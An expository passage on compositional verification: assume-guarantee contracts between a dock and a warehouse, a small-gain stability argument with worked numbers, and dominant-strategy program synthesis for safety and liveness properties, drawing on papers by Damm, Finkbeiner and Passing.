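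A long quiet period is weaker evidence that learners have settled than it may seem. If rounds were independent, 10,000 of them without a departure would show with 95% confidence that departures occur in fewer than about 0.03% of rounds. That bound isn't justified for learners, because they carry their experience from one round to the next, and a new price or competitor can change their behaviour in many rounds at once.

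### Several domains in a loop

Two verified domains can be neighbours. Suppose the dock sends goods to a verified warehouse, which sends empty trucks back. Each domain's proof assumes steady traffic from the other, so each proof relies on the other domain's guarantee. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) calls this the circularity problem.

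The solution is to measure how much each domain amplifies disturbances. Suppose the dock's traffic departs from its normal level by at most 1.5 times the warehouse's last departure, plus 0.05 from other causes. The warehouse's departs by at most 0.5 times the dock's, plus 0.05. A disturbance that goes around the loop returns at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times its original size, so it dies out, although the dock alone would amplify it. In the long run, the dock stays within

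(0.05 + 1.5 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.5

of normal, and the warehouse within 0.3. The dock's largest departure is ten times the disturbance that either domain starts with, so its safety proof has to allow for the whole loop. If the product of the two factors were 1 or more, this argument would give no limit at all.

Control engineers call this a *small-gain* condition. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems, Incremental Stability, Detectability* gives a more general version, in which the amplification can depend on the size of the disturbance. The two fleets at the dock also form a loop. At k = 2, each fleet passes on at most 2/3 of the other's change, so the product is at most 4/9.

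Operators can also search for compatible contracts. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) gives a procedure that adjusts the contracts of two connected systems in turn until neither guarantee changes. If the procedure stops, each system can meet its contract, and the assumptions and guarantees agree.

The domains' promises need to describe what happens round by round. If the dock's promise is to settle after the warehouse does, and the warehouse's is to settle after the dock does, both promises can hold without either domain ever settling. The factors above avoid this because they limit each domain's traffic according to what the other has already done.

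### Dominant strategies in program synthesis

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to generate programs for several processes separately. In *reactive synthesis*, a computer derives a program from a specification of how the program must respond to its inputs. A *winning* program meets the specification whatever the inputs are, but a process that depends on others to cooperate can rarely do this.

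In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner introduced a weaker standard called *remorsefree dominance*. A dominant program meets the specification on every sequence of inputs for which some other program would have met it. This is the same kind of dominance as in the second-price auction, except that the outcome is success or failure instead of a payoff. However, the processes share one specification and the designer writes all their programs, so the method suits an operator's own domains better than outside fleets.

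Damm and Finkbeiner prove in *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems* that, for safety properties, dominant programs for two processes together form a dominant program for the pair. A *safety property* is one whose violations always show up after finitely many steps, such as "traffic never exceeds 1.2". If any program for the pair can meet the specification, the combined one does. Programs can therefore be synthesised one process at a time, although the general problem for two or more processes is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

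The result fails for *liveness properties*, which require something to happen eventually. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, give an example in which two processes must each eventually send a message. Waiting for the other's message first is a dominant strategy, because the specification fails anyway if that message never comes. But if both wait, neither sends anything. A promise that neighbours will settle "eventually" has the same weakness, whereas a promise that they will settle within a stated T is a safety property.

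Damm and Finkbeiner's remedy limits how many steps a process may take without making progress. But somebody has to choose the limit, and if it is too low for any program to meet, every program counts as dominant. Finkbeiner and Passing instead compare programs directly. Under their *delay-dominance*, whenever a program fails to make progress, every alternative must also fail to make progress then or later. This stops the processes in the example from waiting for each other. The method works for many liveness properties, but it depends on how the designer represents the specification as an automaton.

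A process may also have no dominant program until another process's program is fixed. In *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)* (2020), Finkbeiner and Passing consider a car whose acceleration unit has no guarantee that the gearing unit will respond correctly. The gearing unit has a dominant program, so they generate it first, and the acceleration unit then has a winning program. Generating the programs in this order resembles iterated elimination. *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* (2021) has each process publish a certificate of its behaviour for the others to rely on, and finds advantages over synthesis based on dominant strategies.

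Damm and Finkbeiner also prove that a process has a dominant program exactly when there is a single weakest assumption about its surroundings that lets it meet its specification. A computer can construct this assumption from the program. The assumption for the dock's controller might allow traffic above 1.2 whenever the crane is idle, and the operator could then set a looser cap or a lower charge.
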